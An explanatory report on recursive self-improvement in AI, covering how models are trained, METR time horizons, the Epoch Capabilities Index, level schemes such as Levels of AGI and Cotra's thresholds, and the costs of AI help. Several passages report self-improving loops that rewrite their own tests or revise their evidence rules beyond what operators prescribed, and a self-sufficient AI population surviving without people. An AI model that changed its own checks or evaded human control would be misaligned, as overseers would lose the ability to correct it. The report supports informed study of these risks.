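# Stages of AI self-improvement, from first gains to self-sustaining progress

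## How AI systems are improved and what recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next ones. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine able to design better machines. For decades it stayed close to a thought experiment, because people did nearly all the work of improving AI. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have changed that. They write software, run experiments and carry out research tasks under direction. By September 2026 Claude led 26% of model research and development at Anthropic, the company that makes it, though still under human supervision, according to an Associated Press article that ran as the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*

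A figure like that doesn't show whether AI help only saves a company time or money, or also makes each new system quicker to build than the last. In the second case, progress would keep speeding up even with no more people or chips. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how developers make a model and what makes the next one better.

### How developers make a large model

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers show the network examples, measure its errors, and use an optimisation procedure to adjust the weights and reduce those errors, rather than writing its rules by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science for policymakers, divides this work into stages, which overlap in practice.

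Teams begin by collecting text, code and images from across the internet, removing duplicates and filtering out harmful material. In pretraining, they train the network on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. With text, the network mostly learns to predict what comes next. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or finish tasks.

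Post-training supplies that practice. Developers may continue training the model on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as radiological images for a medical model. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure makes rewarded behaviour more likely and penalised behaviour less likely. In one version, human raters provide the reward by marking which answers they prefer. In another, an automatic checking procedure provides it by running the model's code against a set of tests or comparing its answer to a maths problem with the known one. This procedure is called a verifier, and the technique is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

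Developers then put the model inside a larger system. They add web access, filters, a chat window and often "scaffolding", which is software that lets the model plan, use tools and act over many steps. A model with this scaffolding is called an agent. A coding agent, for instance, can open and edit files, run the program and try again when it fails.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation while the model is in use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and pretraining runs. This matters for self-improvement because a developer can redo the later stages without repeating months of pretraining.

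### What makes the next model better, and where AI can help

Four inputs drive progress across these stages: better algorithms, computing power, data and the work of researchers.

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same result with less computation. Economists measure this as algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training computation that a given level of capability requires. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gains with the training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining performance. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019, when GPT-2 came out, and 2026, or by a factor of roughly two and a half each year. AI can contribute by rewriting training code. In a test that Anthropic runs on each new model, Claude receives code that trains a small network and must make the code run as fast as possible while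 still passing the same correctness checks. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, gives the average speedup as about 3 times for a model from May 2025 and about 52 times for one from April 2026. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so it is not an estimate of how much faster Anthropic trains its real models.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments. An AI system cannot create more chips, but it can help a company waste less of the computing power it has. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer asked Claude to investigate, and in about two hours it traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix.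 This work would normally take two or three days.

AI models most often help with data by writing training material for other models. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned other models on step-by-step reasoning from its R1 model.

Researchers' own work is the most varied input. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) uses a scheme from the research group Epoch AI to divide it into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. AI often helps with routine problems, such as broken experiments. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for these, but attendance fell during 2026 as people took them to coding agents instead, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Agents did more of every kind of research activity in August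 than in January, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of their output. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

### Three meanings of one term

All of this is AI helping to build AI, but definitions differ on whether it counts as recursive self-improvement. An Associated Press survey of definitions, published in the Los Angeles Times, found that some leading companies use the term whenever AI contributes to improving models, while others reserve it for AI that improves models fully autonomously. Economists also use the term in another sense, which concerns the pace of progress regardless of who does the work.

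Under the broadest definition, recursive self-improvement includes any contribution AI makes to its successor. OpenAI, in a November follow-up to its September report, defines the term as "the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical essay from the research organisation Forethought, uses an even wider definition, which includes cases where people do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. In this sense the process has been under way for some time. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. The broad definition describes this practice accurately but gives little guidance about what comes next.

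Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with no human involvement, and adds that no such system exists yet. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) that each version of Claude could build the next. Others use the term more loosely. A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had applied it to AI that merely helps speed up AI research. This inconsistency affects public debate. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an account of the term's sudden popularity in June 2026, traces the surge to Anthropic's figures on how much code its engineers produce. Many observers responded that a coding agent that engineers direct and check is far from a system that manages the whole process.

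Cunningham and colleagues find the term "recursive self-improvement" so inconsistent that they base their analysis on self-sustaining acceleration instead. This means that AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities even if outside inputs, such as human labour and training computation, do not grow. They distinguish this from "automatability", the point at which AI can make technological improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at equal cost. A company could reach that point and still employ researchers because of regulation or slow adoption.

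Full automation and accelerating progress can each occur without the other. In a fully automated laboratory, progress would slow if each improvement took twice as much work to find as the last while the AI workforce became only slightly more productive. In another laboratory, people might still choose every research direction, yet progress could accelerate for a time if each new model sped up the remaining work enough. Journalists would probably call both recursive self-improvement.

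From here on, this report uses "recursive self-improvement" on its own broadly, to mean that AI helps build better AI, which helps build the next, however much of the work people still do. "Full automation" means people no longer do any of the work, and "self-sustaining acceleration" has the economists' meaning.

### Research loops and self-training loops

AI can help improve AI in two different ways. One is a research loop, in which AI improves the methods developers use to build the next system. An example of this kind of work is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance in the least time on standard hardware, changing only the training approach. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 documented steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had six AI models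 attempt the same task, starting from a recipe that people had already optimised heavily. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, found real improvements of about 1 and 1.5 percent, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. Even the successful attempts did not complete the loop, because someone would still have to apply the improvements to the training of the next agent, and tricks that work on a small model do not always work on a large one.

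In a self-training loop, a model learns from its own checked answers in one field. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems is the standard case. Suppose a model writes sixteen solutions to a problem and a checker finds that four reach the correct answer. The training procedure adjusts the weights to make reasoning like that in those four solutions more likely. After many rounds, the model solves problems that it used to fail, and its new solutions become further training material. People still design the training method, including the problems, the checker and the learning algorithm, and the loop changes none of these.

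The two routes can overlap, because programming has good automatic checks and is a large part of AI research. A model that trains itself to write better code may become a better research assistant. How much this helps AI research more broadly is uncertain. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, notes that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

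### Two measures of capability

Any claim that AI progress is accelerating needs a scale to measure it on, and most of the debate relies on two.

METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define it as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The researchers first time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. They then run the model on the same tasks and fit a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

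*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *h* is the time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half. With a horizon of one hour and *β* = 1, the model would succeed on 80% of fifteen-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour ones. The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, and the model itself may need far less time than a person, or more. By Anthropic's account, the horizon of its models rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later, and to twelve hours a year after that.

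The main weakness lies in the tasks, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes as self-contained and fully specified. A two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, with none of the background that real jobs demand. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds from METR's own list of limitations that a program scores every task in the original suite and that none involves dealing with other agents. He concludes that the measure reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers. That goes too far, since the same tasks show large and steady gains from model to model, but the gap to real work is wide. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points to internal data from OpenAI and Google. On OpenAI's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without help only 46% of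 the time in October 2026. The comparison with METR's results is rough, because the models and the ways of estimating human time differ.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its test, as described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

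The Epoch Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model ranks as more capable if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark ranks as harder if capable models do badly on it. A statistical procedure estimates capability and difficulty together. It fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark that gives a model's expected score at each level of the index, so the index can compare two models that never took the same test. The scale has arbitrary units and no maximum. Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

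In theory, ten points represent the same advance anywhere on this scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, disputes that any existing measure of AI has this property. He argues that nobody has a unit of capability that stays constant the way a degree Celsius does for temperature. The time horizon has a similar problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This matters for judging acceleration, because the same progress can look steady on one scale and explosive on another. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, so linear growth on the index would appear as exponential growth in hours.

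## Proposed levels of general AI and of self-improvement

The time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index both rise smoothly, and neither marks the point at which AI starts to do something qualitatively new. Researchers and companies have proposed scales with named levels to mark such points. Some rank what an AI system can do, and others rank how much of the work of improving AI could be done without people. A system can rank high on one kind of scale and low on the other. For example, a very capable chatbot may contribute nothing to its successor, while a modest program can run an improvement loop unaided on a narrow problem.

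### Levels of what a system can do

The best-known capability scale is "Levels of AGI", which Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose name for AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Morris and colleagues wanted graded steps, much like the standard levels for self-driving cars, instead of a single disputed threshold. They rated systems on performance and generality. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) defines performance as how a system compares with people on a given task, and generality as the range of tasks on which the system reaches a chosen standard of performance.

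The performance scale has six levels. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) describes its two ends, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the percentiles for the upper levels.

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| 2, Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
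| 3, Expert | 90th percentile |
| 4, Virtuoso | 99th percentile |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every person |

A system can reach a level either on a narrow set of tasks or in general, which requires meeting the standard on most tasks. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, counts as a narrow Virtuoso. The general systems of 2024 were only at the Emerging level.

A general rating can hide uneven abilities. A model that codes better than 95% of professional programmers but plans long projects no better than a beginner is an Expert at coding. Its general level depends on how well it does most other tasks, so even a large improvement in coding might not raise that level. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 that the scale has only two categories of breadth, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they instead proposed five grades of generality, based on how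 many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are.

Morris and colleagues graded autonomy separately, by how people and the system work together, so a system can reach a high level without acting alone. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits them with making this explicit, but points out that no fixed procedure exists for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks behind them. A later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), treats the 2023 scale as a first step and adds a list of the cognitive abilities that a general system should match. The reason it gives is that existing tests miss much of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. Without those comparisons, nobody can tell whether a model meets the scale's percentile thresholds.

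Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had shown its staff a five-level scale for AI. Level 1 is chatbots, which hold a conversation. Level 2 is reasoners, which solve problems about as well as a highly educated person. Level 3 is agents, which take actions on a user's behalf. Level 4 is innovators, which help with invention. Level 5 is organizations, which can do the work of an entire organization. At the time, OpenAI placed itself at Level 1 and thought it was close to Level 2. The levels are easy to remember but hard to apply, because they set no standard, such as a percentile, for how well or how often a system must do the work. For example, a model that contributes one useful idea to a research team and a model that supplies all of the team's ideas both fit the description of Level 4.

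The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, uses milestones tied to AI research. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) begins with the automated coder, an AI that can do all of a company's coding without human programmers. Next is the superhuman AI researcher, which also takes over "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right lesson from them, so human researchers are no longer needed. This is followed by an AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and, finally, by superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans at virtually all of them.

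These definitions have changed once already. The first milestone in "AI 2027" was the "superhuman coder", whose definition also specified how many copies a company could run and how much faster than its best engineer they had to work. The newer automated coder milestone requires only that the AI can replace the coding staff. Of the three capability scales, the AI Futures milestones are the most relevant to self-improvement because they separate the part of AI research that AI might take over early from the part it might take over later.

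### Removing the people, or removing the AI

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the future of AI in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, ranks whole fields of work instead of models. She asks how far a field's output would fall if every person in it stopped working, and how far it would fall if every AI system did. In farming, the loss from removing people has always been 100%, because the machines would sit idle without them. Cotra guesses that removing the machines would cut yields by well over 90%. The two losses can add up to far more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other.

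Cotra uses this test to define three thresholds. Let *P* be the pace of progress with people and AI together, *P*<sub>H</sub> the pace with people alone, and *P*<sub>A</sub> the pace with AI alone.

- Adequacy: *P*<sub>A</sub> > 0. AI can make some progress by itself, however slowly.
- Parity: *P*<sub>A</sub> > *P*<sub>H</sub>. Losing the AI would slow the field more than losing the people.
- Supremacy: *P*<sub>A</sub> > *P*. Removing the people would speed the field up.

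Computers have passed the point of supremacy in chess. Someone who wanted to win as many games as possible per dollar would use computers alone, because a human partner adds cost but no strength.

Suppose a laboratory makes 100 units of progress a year with people and AI, 40 with people alone, and none with AI alone. AI has made its researchers two and a half times as productive, but the laboratory has not reached adequacy, because the AI still depends completely on people to make progress. If later systems could make 5 units alone, the laboratory would be past adequacy. At 50 it would be past parity, since losing the AI would reduce progress by 60 units and losing the people would reduce it by only 50. It would reach supremacy only when the AI alone could make more than 100 units.

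By the same arithmetic, parity can arrive well before people become dispensable. If AI makes a laboratory *u* times as fast as its people would be alone, then *P*<sub>H</sub> = *P*/*u*, and AI reaches parity once it can sustain more than 1/*u* of the joint pace by itself, or more than a quarter if the uplift is fourfold. Cotra had earlier used a stricter test for "full automation of AI R&D", under which the leading company could dismiss its whole technical staff and lose less than 25% of its pace. The AI alone must therefore sustain more than three quarters of the joint pace. Cotra describes the 25% as fairly arbitrary. Some people would still be useful at that point, so "full automation" here does not require that people do none of the work.

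Cotra applies the three thresholds to two fields, which gives six milestones. AI research covers the design and training of models. AI production covers everything physical needed to make and run them, including chip factories, the companies that equip those factories, and power plants.

Cotra thinks research adequacy is very close. She would not be shocked if AI had already reached it, and she expects it within a couple of years at most. Research parity might take another couple of years. She expects research supremacy within a year after that, because parity would in effect give the field millions of researchers where it now has thousands. The step from parity to supremacy is the most speculative, since it depends on how much a larger AI workforce can achieve when chips and experiments do not multiply as fast. Cotra thinks that AI past research supremacy would learn new skills from far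 less data, including the skills needed to operate robots and run mines. Reaching the three production thresholds would then mostly require building enough robots and putting AI in enough places. At production supremacy, human involvement would do more harm than good in any physical task whose success an outsider could check. Whether AI production could ever run without people is disputed.

A related milestone that also relies on the removal test is the "self-sufficient AI population". Cotra defined it in Planned Obsolescence at the start of 2026 as a set of AI systems, with their chips, power supply, factories and robots, that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. At first they might only make their code more efficient and fit more copies onto existing chips. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, build data centres and replace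 whatever wore out. Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

Self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as ability. If an AI could run a power plant but the plant still relied on human crews, the AI population would not be self-sufficient. Cotra considers this an advantage of the definition, because she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate as soon as they can, and anyone who expects years of delay has a real disagreement with her about the future. The milestone is roughly equivalent to adequacy in AI production. It does not require the systems to get smarter, so an AI population could be self-sufficient without improving itself.

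### Levels of self-improvement

Cotra's test measures only a field's output, whereas a scheme published in September 2026 by researchers in China is based on which parts of the improvement process AI controls. The researchers ask what it would take to develop "the last AI built by humans", a system capable of creating its own successors. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes their five levels. At the lowest level, people lead most of the development. At higher levels, AI becomes better at identifying its own weaknesses and deciding how to address them. At the highest level, it makes "meta-improvements", improving the way it improves itself.

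Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026) present what appears to be the same scheme in *Compile Once, Run Cheap* and attribute it to Duan and colleagues. They describe the first three levels as carrying out an improvement, choosing a strategy for it, and acquiring the experience to learn from, and the fifth as improving the system that makes the improvements.

Suppose an AI system tries ten training recipes a week and keeps the best one. If the resulting model scores higher each week, the product is improving. If the system also learns to recognise poor recipes early, so that ten attempts now yield as much as thirty used to, the process is improving too, which is meta-improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in the 2000s defined recursive self-improvement as an expansion of a system's capacity to improve, as opposed to better performance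 on its tasks. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes four parts of the process that a system can change: the experience it collects, the feedback it learns from, its learning or search routine, and the test used to choose which candidates to keep.

A loop can achieve a good deal without any of this. Bai and colleagues had language models write control programs for a simulated two-armed robot, study the failures and repair the programs. In all eight controlled comparisons, a repair session that started from the previous version and its test records produced a better program than a fresh rewrite. Against the best of several fresh attempts, repair won five comparisons and lost three. Throughout, the model that wrote the programs kept the same weights, prompts, tools and method of diagnosis. Bai and colleagues therefore place their loop at the first three levels and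 do not claim the fifth.

A-Evolve-Training, an AI system that Live Science gives as an example of limited self-improvement, went further. Over four rounds, it tried different training techniques on a language model with 30 billion weights and used the results to change its approach to the next experiments. *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) reports that the system worked without human intervention and finished within one point of the best human entry. The system also changed the improvement process itself by revising its own rules of evidence in ways that its operator would not have prescribed. The result comes from one base model and one benchmark, and the system's developers had limited and audited in advance what it could change.

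A changed improvement procedure may be no better than the old one. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, describe a direct way to check, which they call a swap test. Researchers give the earlier and later procedures the same starting system and the same budget, then compare the resulting systems. Otherwise, the later procedure may look better only because it started with a better model. Chen and colleagues read 114 studies of self-improving systems and found 26 that claimed a better improvement procedure. Of these, 23 reported some related comparison, but only four tested the procedures with the same starting system and a matched budget.

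A rival scale for robots includes such a requirement in its top level. In *Who Improves the Robot?*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) define levels L0 to L5 by whether a system changes only how it performs tasks or also its improvement procedure, and by whether the gains appear on one task or several.

| | Gains on one task | Gains across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Changes how it performs tasks | L1 | L3 |
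| Also changes its improvement procedure | L2 | L4 |

L0 covers systems that keep no change of their own, or keep one only because people intervened. L5 requires everything in L4 plus evidence from an independent evaluator that each revised procedure produces a better system than its predecessor, given the same starting point and budget. Zhou and colleagues found no published robot system that met this standard. Duan and colleagues' top level, at least as Bai and colleagues describe it, depends on what a system does, whereas L5 also depends on what someone has shown about it. Two people using different scales could therefore agree on every fact about a system and still give it different levels.

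Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, doubts that experiments like A-Evolve-Training lead anywhere near the highest level. He told Live Science that programs have refined themselves through feedback for decades, and that real recursive self-improvement would also require a system to enhance its own hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. That standard is close to Cotra's AI production milestones, well beyond AI research. His objection is fair when applied to claims about AI that builds its successors with no human support, but it does not rule out large gains from better software on chips that people continue to make. The researchers who proposed the scheme raise the more practical problem that self-improvement is pointless at any level if developing and testing each new version costs more than the improvement is worth.

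The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, approaches the boundary from a safety perspective. In August, it announced a research programme with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and an $875,000 grant (*IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). Krystal Jackson, who directs the programme, asks in its first essay, *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

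A threshold for requiring safeguards may fall in a different place from a scientific one. Zhou and colleagues assign their top level only after someone has demonstrated the gain, but a regulator might want safeguards around a loop that can rewrite its own tests long before anyone has shown that it works. The share of work that AI does is a poor guide for either purpose. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues, rising AI participation does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process of improvement.

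### One company on six scales

Leading laboratories are already close to having AI write nearly all the code while people choose the experiments. According to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The Los Angeles Times explains that when Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" a piece of research, it means Claude can complete most of the task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. Someone still has to write that prompt, and Yang, an expert quoted in Der Spiegel (2026), says that people decide which part of the code the AI should improve and have to check what it produces.

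| Scale | Where the company falls | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | No definite general level | Coding is only one of the tasks that count |
| OpenAI's five levels | Level 3, agents | AI carries out long tasks, but people supply the research ideas |
| AI Futures milestones | Just short of automated coder | The company still needs some programmers |
| Cotra's thresholds, AI research | Probably short of adequacy | Research would soon stall without people |
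| Level 1 to Level 5 | Near the bottom | AI carries out improvements that people have chosen |
| Zhou and colleagues' L0 to L5 | L0 | People still drive the loop |

Some of these placements are debatable. Zhou and colleagues wrote their levels for robots, so the last row is an analogy. An AI that suggested a few good experiments might qualify as an OpenAI innovator even if people made every final choice. The entry for Cotra's scale follows her judgement of current AI companies. If teams of agents replaced all the researchers, she expects they would get badly stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She is not certain, because tens of thousands of agents writing poor code might still advance the field a little over several years.

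The scales disagree mostly because they rate different things. Levels of AGI and OpenAI's levels rate a model, regardless of how much the company uses it. The AI Futures milestones are based on which jobs the model could take over. Cotra considers what would happen to the entire field if the people left, and the two self-improvement scales are based on who controls the loop. The company can therefore be near the top of one scale and at the bottom of another.

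Dependence on AI is a separate matter. Business Standard describes an internal survey that asked 130 Anthropic employees how much more they produced with AI, and the typical answer was about four times as much. Anthropic suspects that its productivity figures overstate the gain. If the survey were right, and if output at work translated directly into research progress, the company's research would slow by three quarters without AI and stop without people. AI would still fall short of adequacy, but it would pass both adequacy and parity once it could sustain a little more than a quarter of the current pace alone.

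None of the six placements shows whether progress is speeding up, since automation and acceleration can each occur without the other. If the company let AI choose the experiments and AI chose them badly, the company would move up the scales that rank by autonomy while its research slowed down. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which sets out six levels of scientific autonomy, similarly acknowledges that a Level 3 system may make an important discovery while a Level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work.

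### Whether the steps come in order

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, reject the idea, suggested by numbered levels, that a system must climb one level at a time. They describe self-improving systems along three dimensions: how long a change lasts, how much of itself a system can modify, and how much of the loop runs without outside help. These need not increase together. A coding assistant might keep a library of lessons for years without changing its learning method, while an experimental program might rewrite its learning method in an afternoon and then discard the result, so there is no useful way to say which is more advanced.

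Zhou and colleagues' grid has the same difficulty, although they designed it to keep two dimensions apart. A robot at L3 improves across many tasks with a fixed procedure, while a robot at L2 has revised its procedure, but only for one task. L3 is numbered higher, yet a robot can reach it without ever revising its procedure, as L2 requires. Zhou and colleagues cite a warning from Wu and colleagues against collapsing independent dimensions into a single ladder of autonomy.

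Where self-improvement falls in the sequence also depends on how it is defined. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) puts "Self-Improving AI" third of five steps, below both "Baby AGI" and full AGI. To qualify, a system must, among other things, keep gaining capability per unit of resources for seven consecutive days in at least one domain and leave a record of its changes that others can audit. A narrow program might meet these requirements. Under Anthropic's definition, which requires full automation, self-improvement would probably come after many general abilities. Each ordering is reasonable for its own definition, but neither is evidence about which ability will arrive first.

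Cotra's thresholds have a firmer order, at least within one field. As long as adding AI does not make a field slower than its people would be alone, *P* is at least as large as *P*<sub>H</sub>. Any field past supremacy must then be past parity, and any field past parity must be past adequacy, because *P*<sub>H</sub> cannot be less than zero. A field could cross all three at once, but not in reverse order. No such logic connects the two fields, so the claim that AI research will reach supremacy before AI production reaches adequacy is a forecast. It could turn out wrong if robots spread quickly while research remained hard to automate.

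Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, told Live Science that the "last AI" scheme describes a gradual handover of responsibility, so there may never be an obvious last model that people built. Cotra accepts that her own milestones may be similarly hard to pinpoint. She expects a period in which AI does most of the research and robots do much of the physical work, but nobody can be sure how replaceable the few remaining people are. Companies might also pass research adequacy without noticing, because no one would hand the work to AI when it could only just do it.

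The argument for thresholds is that forecasts are nearly meaningless without them. Cotra observes that changing the exact definition of powerful AI can double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects it within a few years. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The policy writer Dean Ball argued that Claude Opus 4.5 more or less met that definition. Cotra disagreed, noting among other things that the model could not run a vending machine at a profit. Much of their dispute was about how to read words such as "most", and a clearer definition would have shown whether they also expected different things to happen.

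A stable definition also lets readers see when a forecaster has changed their mind. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the project's previous model had, and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reminded readers that the project had promised to update in both directions. A forecaster using a term as loosely defined as AGI could change its meaning instead of the date, and few readers would notice.

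For that purpose, someone must be able to tell when a system has reached a level, but the levels do not have to form a ladder. The scales differ greatly in how easy they are to test. Researchers can run a swap test this year, but nobody will run Cotra's removal test on a real company, let alone on the world's chip industry. In the Asterisk interview *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra suggested weaker versions that she thinks will matter more for policy. These would establish how many people a given population of AI systems needs to keep going, and whether those people must be experts or could simply follow the AI's directions. Researchers can estimate both while the AI systems still need many people.

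## When AI help is worth more than it costs

Long before AI can carry a field by itself, a company has to decide whether its help is worth paying for. AI help produces a net gain when it adds more to the work than it costs in computing, human direction, checking and repair:

*G* = *A* − (*C* + *D* + *K* + *R*).

Here *A* is the value that AI adds before costs are subtracted. For a job that someone would have done anyway, *A* is the time the job would have taken by hand. *C* is the cost of computing, *D* the time people spend explaining the task and steering the AI, *K* the time they spend checking the result, and *R* the time they spend repairing it. All five need a common unit, such as dollars or hours of an engineer's time.

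Suppose an engineer would need eight hours to fix a bug by hand. With an agent, she spends half an hour describing the problem, an hour and a half checking the fix and an hour repairing it, and the computing costs as much as another hour of her time. The net gain is four hours. Now suppose that half of the agent's fixes are useless, and that she discovers this only when she checks them. On average, the agent then saves four hours of work but takes the equivalent of three and a half to use, so the net gain falls to half an hour.

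Failure rates like this are realistic even when the code seems to work. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the automatic tests in a standard bug-fixing benchmark. Some of the rejected changes may have needed only small repairs, but someone would still have to review them to find out which.

### Where to draw the boundary

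AI help can be a gain or a loss depending on which resources and benefits one counts. The same is true of fusion experiments. In 2022 the National Ignition Facility in the United States fired 192 laser beams at a pellet of hydrogen fuel and got more energy out of the pellet than the beams had put in. *Nuclear Fusion, "AI," and Big Science* (2025) calls this milestone "scientific breakeven". But the building drew far more energy from the grid than the pellet released, so the experiment as a whole was a large net loss.

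For AI, the narrowest boundary is a single task, as in the bug-fixing example. A boundary around one researcher also includes the work that AI cannot speed up and whatever the researcher does with the hours saved. A boundary around the whole company adds the time colleagues spend reviewing code, the cost of training the model, and the chips that coding agents occupy, which cannot run training experiments at the same time. At Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck as engineers began to merge more code, so some of the time saved in writing code turned into extra work for reviewers.

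The measured gain can also be larger when the accounting includes more people. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API, the interface through which other software uses its models, by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic gives it as an example of work that would not have happened without AI, so nobody saved four years of work. The benefit went to everyone who stopped running into the errors.

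### Output, time, productivity and progress

Claims that AI speeds up research can refer to any of four quantities. Output is how much someone produces, such as lines of code. Time saved is how much less time the same task takes with AI than without it. Researcher productivity is the value of everything a researcher gets done in a given period. The rate of capability progress is how quickly a company's models improve. A large increase in one often produces a much smaller increase in another.

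Time saved on some tasks, for instance, raises overall speed by less than people tend to expect. Suppose AI makes 80% of a project ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 8 hours for the accelerated part and 20 for the remainder, or 28 in all. The whole goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 20 hours would remain, and the speedup could never exceed five. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. When AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the overall speedup is

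*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If people must spend ten extra hours reviewing the AI's work, the project takes 38 hours and the speedup drops further, to 2.6.

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they tend to do more of the tasks that have become faster. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four code changes, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time each code change takes. The same work would now take six hours, a speedup of 33%. But the engineer still works eight hours and now produces four documents and eight code changes. This would have taken twelve hours without AI, so the speedup on the new day's work is 50%.

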